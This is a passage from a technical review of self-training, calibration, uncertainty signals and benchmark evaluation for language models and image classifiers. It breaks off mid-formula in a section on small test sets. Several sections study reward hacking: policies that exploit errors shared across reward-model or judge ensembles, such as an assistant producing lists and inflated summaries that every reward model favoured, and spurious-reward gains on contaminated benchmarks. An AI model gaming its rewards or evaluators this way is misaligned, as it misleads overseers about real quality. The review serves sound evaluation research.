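Combining probes helped in some cases, but no combination was reliable across all three problems. When the prompt asked about the accuracy of political statements, only ensembles of probes built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations followed accuracy more closely than political leaning. But on the mixture of mathematics and politics, one such ensemble, weighted by performance on the easy task, was worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A different adjustment to the activations, designed to reduce the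 influence of prominent features, made no appreciable difference when the professor endorsed an answer.

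## Does training on self-generated signals weaken disagreement as a warning?

Training on self-generated signals often weakens disagreement as a warning, but not always. It usually makes a model's repeated answers more alike, so a disagreement threshold chosen before training flags fewer inputs afterwards. Disagreement could still rank inputs well, because it could fall everywhere and remain highest where the model is wrong. In a recent experiment on a small language model, the ranking hardly changed overall but got worse among the most confident answers. Image classifiers that adapt on a mixture of familiar and novel images can become worse at telling them apart, although some methods make them better at it.

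### Fewer differences and more ties

In the earlier majority-vote example, a model gave three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each idealised update doubled the odds of the leading answer. The chance that two sampled answers differ starts at 0.66. It falls to 0.58 after one update, then to 0.43, 0.28 and 0.16, though the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. A user who flags questions when this chance is above 0.5 would stop flagging this one after the second update.

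Training can leave the ranking of questions by uncertainty unchanged. Suppose two other questions have two possible answers each, and the model gives the leading answer a probability of 0.6 on one and 0.9 on the other. After four updates, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.993, so the model is still less sure about the first question. But users have to estimate these probabilities from samples. With ten samples per question, the chance that neither question shows any disagreement rises from 0.2% to 62%, and the user can't rank the questions when they tie. Recovering the order would take many more samples.

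Growing agreement during self-training does not show that a model has improved. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B developed a stronger consensus during test-time reinforcement learning on competition problems, and attributes this to better reasoning. The model may well have improved, but its consensus would have grown even if it hadn't. Drawing more samples during training can speed up the loss of disagreement. In experiments by He and colleagues, majority-vote training converged and collapsed sooner with 16 or more responses per question.

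### Five rounds of self-training

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how self-training affects a model's confidence. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, then trained it on its own answers for two passes, with no voting, filtering or outside check. After each round, the model answered the same 600 multiple-choice exam questions, and they measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option.

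Accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%, and the AUROC of confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones went from 0.711 to 0.704. Both changes are within noise. Over the same period, the average entropy of the model's predictions while it wrote its training answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token.

The overall AUROC obscures a drop in accuracy among the answers a user would be most likely to trust. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from about 104 right answers out of 120 to 96. A user who accepted only those answers would have seen 50% more errors.

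Before measuring overconfidence, Sumit and colleagues had to correct the starting model, which had an average confidence of 96% at 57% accuracy. They divided its raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two options score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. The starting model needed a temperature of about 10.5. They kept that temperature fixed, and after five rounds average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

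### Why the model sharpened

Training a model on its own samples doesn't necessarily sharpen its predictions. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.4. Training raises that answer's raw score in proportion to 0.6 each time the model samples it, and lowers the score in proportion to 0.4 each time the model samples another answer. The average change is proportional to 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

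Two common design choices upset this balance. The first was to sample only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a single token had at least 95%, the sampler always chose it, so training treated a likely token as a certain one. This happened at 73% of tokens in the starting model and 90% after five rounds. The second was to train twice on each answer, which pulls the model towards that sample instead of the whole distribution it came from.

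The standard procedure kept 80% of the entropy from one round to the next. Sampling without the cut-off kept 86%, and training once on each answer kept 94%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat throughout the experiment, although Sumit and colleagues ran that combination only once.

Neither change would prevent sharpening under a majority-vote reward. If the leading answer wins every vote, training raises its probability whichever answer the model samples, so the updates no longer cancel out.

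### What recalibration can restore

A new temperature after each round might correct the overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues chose it without labels by adjusting it until the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the corrected starting model on the same questions. The table shows this method with several training procedures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

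| Training procedure | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error, old temperature | Calibration error, label-free temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass per answer | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two samples per question, no cut-off | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
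| Half the answers from outside | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. It improved the ranking but left the model underconfident, which the new temperature largely corrected. Sumit and colleagues recommend combining focal loss with the new temperature, but caution that training less might produce some of the same improvement in ranking.

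However, recalibration barely helped the standard procedure. Even a temperature fitted with labels gave a calibration error of 0.089, and the model's AUROC stayed at about 0.70. The evidence that a label-free temperature works comes mainly from procedures that made the model underconfident, so it is weaker evidence that such a temperature can correct the overconfidence that self-training causes.

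A user applying this correction after a distribution shift should run the original model on the new inputs to get the target entropy. If the target came from familiar inputs, the correction would remove any real rise in uncertainty along with the unwanted change.

The effects are small, and they come from one model and 600 questions. The experiment measured confidence in a chosen option, not disagreement between samples, and it didn't compare familiar inputs with novel ones.

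Sample disagreement can fail much more severely as a warning after other kinds of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the trained versions. When answers that the trained models had got wrong with at least 95% confidence were resampled, the same false answer appeared again in 68% of cases.

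That training used outside data and preferences, so self-generated signals can't explain the result. But the result does show that sharper answers can come with a much worse ranking, which didn't happen in Sumit and colleagues' five rounds. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) notes that researchers still have little systematic understanding of how fine-tuning changes these signals.

### Novel images before and after adaptation

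Direct tests of novelty detection before and after self-training come mostly from image classifiers. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, gave classifiers heavily corrupted images while they adapted. Half of each batch belonged to known classes and half were pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none. The table gives accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC for detecting the house numbers:

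| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.78 | 53.3% | 0.61 |
| Recalculated μ and σ only | 84.2% | 0.80 | 57.2% | 0.72 |
| Tent | 79.4% | 0.65 | 54.7% | 0.65 |
| EATA | 80.9% | 0.84 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.92 | 59.1% | 0.89 |

On CIFAR-100, recalculating the normalisation statistics alone, which doesn't use the model's predictions, improves detection from 0.61 to 0.72. Tent, which also minimises entropy, reaches only 0.65. On both datasets, then, adding entropy minimisation to recalculation made detection worse. Tent lowers the entropy of every prediction, including those for house numbers, which removes part of the difference that a detector relies on. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) gives the same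 explanation.

Accuracy can improve while detection gets worse. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test but reset the classifier before each kind of corruption. Tent raised accuracy on known classes from 81.7% to 85.3% but lowered the AUROC for detection from 0.78 to 0.70. SoTTA had the highest accuracy, 86.3%, and the lowest AUROC, 0.68.

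UniEnt avoids this by lowering entropy for images that are likely familiar and raising it for those that are likely novel. It divides each batch into these groups by using the original network's features to measure how similar each image is to the known classes. The division should work best when a batch contains similar numbers of familiar and novel images, as in these tests. Li and Shelhamer found that the share of novel images strongly affects existing methods, and that share is unknown in practice.

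Li and Shelhamer also tried a simpler change, giving each class an independent probability so that the network could give them all low values. Most classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so some class always gets support. With the independent probabilities, Tent raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83, and accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary Tent.

Earlier work on pseudo-labels found that novel images can end up in a single familiar class. In one experiment in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023), the final classifier gave every image from four unknown classes the same label, probably because labelled data can correct mistakes on familiar images but not on novel ones. In some tests in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), existing detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, so the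 classifier was more confident on novel images than on familiar ones.

Self-training on familiar images alone may be safer. *Improving colonoscopy lesion classification using semi-supervised deep learning* (2020) describes a classifier trained on 1,921 labelled images taken under white light and 1,518 unlabelled ones. Its AUROC for detecting images taken under a different kind of light was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for a classifier trained only on the labelled images. The unlabelled set contained no images taken under the different light, so training never made the classifier confident about them.

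None of these studies measured disagreement. Ordinary ensembles disagree mostly where their members are unsure, so running Tent on every member would probably reduce disagreement on novel images too. Pseudo-labels could increase it if each member assigned the novel images to a different class, much as Țifrea and colleagues did on purpose.

### Networks that teach each other

Disagreement between models can disappear when they learn from each other's labels. Suppose one network classifies by colour and another by shape, and both receive unlabelled blue triangles. They disagree, which correctly marks the triangles as unfamiliar. If the shape network then trains on the colour network's labels, both will give blue triangles the same class, which removes the warning even though the correct class is no clearer than before.

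Researchers encountered this convergence while training networks on data with many wrong labels. In Co-teaching, two networks choose training examples for each other, in the hope that each will filter out errors the other would miss. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) reports that the two networks gradually become alike, until the method works like a single network choosing its own examples. *JointMatch* (2023) describes the same problem for text classifiers that exchange pseudo-labels.

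Convergence isn't always a bad sign, since two networks' predictions should become more alike when both are learning the right answers. In *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022), accuracy rose as the networks' predictions converged.

One remedy is to train only on examples where the networks disagree, which keeps the networks from becoming too similar but makes training slower and less stable. *JointMatch* uses all the examples and gives more weight to those where the networks disagree. These methods aim to improve accuracy, and a separate test would be needed to show whether the disagreement they preserve still identifies novel inputs.

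### Optimising against several reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of responses. Those choices are outside labels, but nobody labels the new responses that the language model produces during reinforcement learning. Training the language model this way causes a distribution shift by moving its responses away from those the reward model learned from.

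In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar responses the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. After a language model was trained by reinforcement learning to score highly on one of them, the reward models agreed less about how to rank its new responses. They disagreed more when training allowed the language model to move further from its starting point, and when their pretraining differed.

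Here, optimisation increased disagreement among the reward models. They stayed fixed while the responses shifted to kinds whose scores the reward models' training had not determined. In majority-vote training, by contrast, the compared answers come from the model that is changing.

This rise in disagreement is useful because when only one reward model gives a response a very high score, that score is probably an error, and averaging the models' scores reduces it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a small simulated world with two rooms, where an agent should stay in the inner one. Single reward models sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in the outer room, where they had little data. Averaging five models lowered those rewards, and new agents trained on the average no longer failed.

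Averaging reward models' scores doesn't remove errors they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of reward models and found that about half its replies were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement gave no warning of them.

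### The part of the error that disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of this limit. In their simplest case, judge j's error on a response is

eⱼ = c + uⱼ,

where c is shared by all J judges and uⱼ belongs to that judge alone. If the parts are independent and average zero, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

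expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for the response. The shared error c appears only in the first line. It cancels from the second because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

Suppose four judges each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the expected disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of the average error is 0.25. If half of each judge's variance is shared, disagreement falls to 0.375 but the variance of the average error rises to 0.625, so lower disagreement here accompanies a less reliable average.

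Five judges who all give an essay 8 out of 10 may all be right, or they may all be overrating an essay that deserves a 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions or outside information about quality.

Selecting for high scores makes the shared error more harmful. If a system picks the best-scoring of K responses, and v is the variance of the error in the judges' average score, then for normally distributed errors the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With 32 responses, this limit is 1.32 for the four independent judges and 2.08 for the four with shared errors. Adding more judges brings the limit towards zero if their errors are independent, but it can't fall below 1.86 if they share errors as these four do.

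*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. As the number of reward models grows, training on their average score approaches the result of training on their expected score. If the expected score is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more exactly.

Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on arithmetic problems, using 32 candidate solutions per problem from a very small language model. At least one solution was right for 37% of the 120 test problems, but choosing by the judges' average score found a right one for only 10%. Using all five judges was about three percentage points better than using one. Rules that penalised disagreement or gave judges different weights did no better than the plain average. Penalising disagreement also favours responses the judges agree on, including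 those they all overrate.

### Keeping some of the signal out of training

One way to preserve disagreement is to use models that already differ before fine-tuning. When Eisenstein and colleagues chose the best of many summaries by average score, those chosen by ensembles whose members differed in pretraining beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85% for single reward models. But the preference for lists and long summaries appeared even in the ensembles with different pretraining. Their members had different random seeds but learned from the same human preferences, which may have led them to make the same mistakes.

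A model kept out of training can't converge with the one being trained, and the simplest choice is a frozen copy of the original. In the three-answer example, after four updates, two samples from the trained model differ with probability 0.16, while a sample from the trained model and one from the frozen copy differ with probability 0.61. The copy preserves the original model's uncertainty with little overhead. However, it can't reveal errors that the original model already made confidently, and it would no longer provide an independent check if a user trained on its disagreements.

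An outside model trained on other data may catch more errors. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a general language model that wasn't. The general model's judgments showed more cases in which further training made responses worse. But even an outside judge is only a rough guide. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended requests. In principle, two outside measures with independent errors can reveal how much error a panel shares. But Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of responses in the arithmetic test, and they estimate that a useful guarantee there would take about 100,000.

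Training can also make a model's answers more varied. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) fine-tunes a model this way so that semantic entropy can detect errors. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on two sets of questions, but two of the three training methods lowered it on trivia.

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, instead recalibrate a model when its inputs seem to change. Their method, SECL, works as follows:

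1. Track the entropy of the model's outputs, and start an update when it rises enough above its running average.
2. For the next 50 questions, ask a frozen copy of the original model whether the answer is true, and compare its response with those for alternative answers.
3. If the model's stated confidence is far from the frozen copy's estimate, train the model to move a small step towards that estimate.

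They tested it on four small models, with 2,000 questions that moved from arithmetic to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Calibration error fell by 56–78%, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But the ranking of right answers above wrong ones improved for only one model:

| Model | Calibration error before and after | AUROC before and after | AUROC of the frozen copy's estimate |
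|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.675 |

On all four models, the frozen copy's estimate was better than the retrained confidence for deciding which answers to check. It takes about six model runs per question, while SECL takes two to five.

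When Hedna and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on agreement among ten samples instead of the frozen copy's estimate, its calibration error rose to 0.432, about two and a half times its value without training. The model learned to state high confidence in answers it merely repeated.

SECL's trigger responds only to rising entropy. A new kind of question that the model answers confidently but wrongly may therefore never set it off, and sharpening makes such answers more likely.

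## What evidence separates a robustness gain from a fit to the test distribution?

A model that has become more robust should do better under shifts it didn't train on, and by more than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. A higher score on one shifted test isn't enough to show either. Self-trained models need further checks because they may have trained on the test questions, and some language models improve on popular mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards.

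### Accuracy beyond what familiar data predict

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They define

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on familiar data),

where β is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same familiar accuracy. They estimate β by fitting a line through models trained without any special technique for robustness. The measure therefore makes sense only for shifts that show the accuracy-on-the-line pattern.

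Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, fitted such a line for a new version of ImageNet's test set:

expected accuracy on the new images = 1.11 × accuracy on the old images − 20.2 points.

The table applies it to an invented classifier and three invented ways of retraining it:

| | Old images | New images | Expected on new images | Effective robustness |
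|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |
| Method A | 80.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| Method B | 76.0% | 67.2% | 64.2% | +3.0 |
| Method C | 66.0% | 56.1% | 53.1% | +3.0 |

Method A raises accuracy on both sets of images, but any ordinary classifier with 80% accuracy on the old images would also get about 68.6% on the new ones. The resulting classifier is better, but it handles the shift no better than expected. Method C has positive effective robustness even though it lowers accuracy on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images that a method causes, which is +4.4 points for A, +3.0 for B and −8.1 for C. They ask for both measures to be positive.

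Classifiers trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels have shown a pattern like method C's in practice. On a test of consistency across video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of Noisy Student, the self-trained classifier with large gains on altered versions of ImageNet. They found 1.1 points on newly collected images, and 2.4 and 7.4 points on two video tests. These gains are real, but the one on new images is far smaller than Noisy Student's jump from 61.0% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A might suggest. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one particular network got wrong, and accuracy on them rises steeply for any model that is better than that network. Another network trained on the same 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of −0.23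 points, so training on those images doesn't guarantee robustness. However, the two networks differ in too many ways to credit self-training with the difference.

Effective robustness can also come from learning one particular shift. Suppose a classifier trains on its own labels for foggy photographs and then does better on fog than its accuracy on clear photographs predicts. It has fitted the foggy distribution, which may be all its user needs, but a claim of general robustness requires a similar gain on snow or a new camera without further training.

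### Rebuilding a test set

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether a decade of tuning had fitted image classifiers to the particular images in two popular test sets. They gathered new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They divide the fall into three parts:

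old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that comes from fitting the specific images in the old test set. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old images and the new ones. Sampling error comes from chance in which images were drawn. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, it is at most about one percentage point in either direction at 95% confidence.

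From AlexNet, an early deep network, to the best network in the comparison, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 points on the new ones. The ranking of models also hardly changed. If later models had improved by fitting the old images, much of their progress should have been missing on the new ones. These results are therefore good evidence against overfitting that grew over the years, although they can't exclude a constant amount shared by every model. Another check points to the distribution gap as the reason for lower accuracy on the new images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy, so small differences in how people select images can account for the drop.

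This is only limited reassurance about self-training. When researchers tune on a test set, they choose the settings that scored best, and that choice passes a little information about the test to the model. Test-time training updates the model's weights directly on the test questions, sometimes for dozens of passes. Researchers have to measure separately how much of the resulting gain extends to other questions.

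### Six explanations for one gain

Suppose a language model's score on a public mathematics test rises from 50% to 70% after it trains on its own majority votes. It may have become better at mathematics, but there are at least five other explanations:

- Sharpening has made single responses match the answer the model already favoured.
- The model has learned to finish its responses in the format that the grading program expects.
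- It saw the test problems before, during pretraining, and now produces the memorised answers more often.
- It has adapted to the questions it trained on and has not improved on others.
- The researchers saved many checkpoints and reported the one with the best test score, which takes labels that a label-free method isn't supposed to use.

Several of these can be true at once. The first two may still be useful to someone who wants a reliable model, but neither gives the model knowledge that would help it with unfamiliar problems.

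### Gains from random and wrong rewards

One way to find out how much a reward contributes is to replace it with a useless one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of mathematics problems with five rewards. The majority-vote labels came from 64 responses per problem, sampled before training. The "incorrect" reward used only problems on which the vote was wrong, and rewarded the wrong answer. The format reward went to any response that put something in the box meant for final answers, and the random reward was a coin toss. The table gives gains in percentage points:

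| Reward | MATH-500 | Share of the gold-label gain | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 | 100% | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 93% | not given |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 83% | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% | 10.2 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 47% | 10.3 |

Without a random-reward control, a high recovery rate for this model is weak evidence that its votes are nearly as informative as gold labels. Majority-vote rewards recovered 93% of the gain from gold labels, but random rewards recovered 74%. The gain from majority voting was 5.7 points larger than the gain from random rewards.

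The pattern depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the useless rewards, whereas OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently for the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not for the others. However, the TTRL paper reports a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the method can work outside the Qwen family.

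Training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math write Python code more often in its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code. Those responses were 60.9% accurate, and the rest were 28.0% accurate. After training, over 90% contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That 11.5-point increase is about half of the gain from random rewards, so the model must have changed in other ways too.

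Some of the gain needed no training. The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of which used a model's own confidence as the reward. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than a properly tested version of the model it started from. Better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature, enough room for long responses and a few worked examples in the prompt can correct these low starting scores. A self-training method should have to beat a starting model that has had all of these.

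### Memorised problems and fresh ones

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen models had seen the test problems, so they showed each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a collection released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. It also reproduced 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems, which raises doubts about those benchmarks too, but none from AIME 2025.

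They then generated problems that no model could have memorised, chains of 5 or 10 arithmetic operations on random numbers. The answers have long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b is the right one. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If b is 200 and the model answers 200.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.799. Each set had 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format. Those gains faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

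They conclude that memorisation is the main cause of the gains from useless rewards. The experiment supports this, but long decimal calculations are both newer than the MATH-500 problems and a different type of problem, so random rewards might fail on them for some other reason.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on incorrect rewards, MATH-500's answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of the problems and solutions became less so. Both stayed hard to predict on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated tests by scaling the activity of certain units there. But they classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards,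 which would also include questions where the model had only learned to give its answer in the right format.

Their control set, LiveMathBench, gives clearer evidence about format. Accuracy rose slightly, and it rose on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. The correctness of the reward therefore can't explain the improvement, and the problems are recent enough that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Yan and colleagues also found the signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, which matters because much of the research on majority-vote rewards uses Qwen3 models.

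### Replies to the contamination account

Two later papers argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs. In an unstable version of the training, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before the run broke down. A more stable version brought comparable gains. A smaller Qwen-Math model, possibly contaminated too, didn't improve as much, so contamination isn't sufficient for a gain. The comparison doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary, though, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it in both models from which the Llama version descends.

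Researchers also disagree about how random rewards work. Reinforcement learning often uses clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 never reaches this limit, since 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1, but less likely tokens can. Without clipping, random pushes up and down would cancel, so clipping might favour whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues adopt this explanation in a 2026 revision of their paper, which also warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect better ability. But Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that accuracy often improved without it.

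Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They define damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but didn't. If n of G responses are correct, the damage averages n(G − n)/G. For 16 responses, that is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct. This average always equals the total advantage that the correct responses would have received with gold labels. The formula may help explain why Chen and colleagues saw smoother training in stronger models, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

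The strongest evidence against a pure memorisation account comes from newly generated word problems, which the model could not have seen before. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on such problems. The checkpoint from the end of main pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points with gold labels and 4.3 with random rewards. A checkpoint from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun a further stage of pretraining on higher-quality and task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

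A second experiment suggests where some of this gain may come from. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Training with random rewards still raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve particular problems from random tokens, so training must have strengthened some general way of responding to a mathematics prompt. Mao and colleagues accept that this could be as superficial as a better way of generating responses.

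The gains also varied widely across runs and checkpoints. At the checkpoint with the 26.8-point average gain, four of the eight runs accounted for most of the improvement. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Mao and colleagues often highlight the best run, which shows how large the gain can be, but users should expect less.

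*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the cause of these gains an open question, since the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Knowing the cause matters less for judging a self-training method than comparing it with training on random rewards, using the same model and test. Any gain that random rewards can also produce shouldn't be credited to the model's own votes.

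### A design that separates the explanations

A fair test trains the same starting model with several rewards and measures each resulting model on several kinds of question. Wilson and colleagues did part of this by using the same questions at every step of their gold-label and majority-vote runs, so the runs differed only in the reward. But they did no runs with random or format-only rewards, and they tested accuracy on MATH-500.

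The table shows a fuller design with invented results. Each figure is a gain in percentage points over the starting model with its best prompt. "New items of the same kind" come from the same public collection as the training inputs. The last column uses items of that kind that people wrote after the model's training cutoff.

| Reward | Training inputs | New items of the same kind | Another domain | Items written after the cutoff |
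|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | +30 | +24 | +6 | +14 |
| Own majority vote | +27 | +20 | +4 | +9 |
| Random | +13 | +13 | 0 | +3 |
| Format only | +12 | +12 | +3 | +3 |

The first column alone shows a gain of 27 points, nearly as large as with gold labels. Seven of those points don't extend to new items, so they reflect adaptation to the training inputs. Another 11 disappear on recent items. Random rewards also lose 10 points there, which suggests that memorised answers account for most of this loss. Format training alone produces three of the remaining nine points, which leaves six that depend on the content of the votes. In the other domain, the same subtraction leaves only one. The subtraction assumes that the effects add up and that the old and recent items are equally hard. One should check the second assumption with people or with models that haven't memorised the old items.

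Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Better general ability | Own votes beat random and format-only rewards in every column, including the last two |
| Sharpening | Single responses improve, but a vote among many responses does not |
| Learned format | Format-only rewards do about as well as own votes, and a better prompt for the starting model removes the gain |
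| Memorised items | Even random rewards help on old items, and the gains mostly vanish on items written after the cutoff |
| Adaptation to the tested inputs | Own votes help much more on the training inputs than on new items |
| Choice of checkpoint | The gain shrinks when researchers fix the stopping point in advance or choose it with separate labels |

A claim about robustness also requires comparing the last two columns with the results of ordinary models. Suppose ordinary models that gain 20 points on the familiar collection usually gain nine on recent items. The nine-point gain from majority voting may then be real, but its effective robustness is zero because ordinary models with the same gain on the familiar collection would be expected to match it.

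Choosing a checkpoint requires particular care with self-generated rewards, because He and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise and then fall. Picking the best of many noisy scores would look like progress even if accuracy were constant. If 20 checkpoints have the same true accuracy and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Selecting checkpoints the same way in the random-reward runs would reveal much of this bias.

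### Thirty problems

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model's chance of success varies between problems, the standard error of its average score is

√[(V + W/k) / n],

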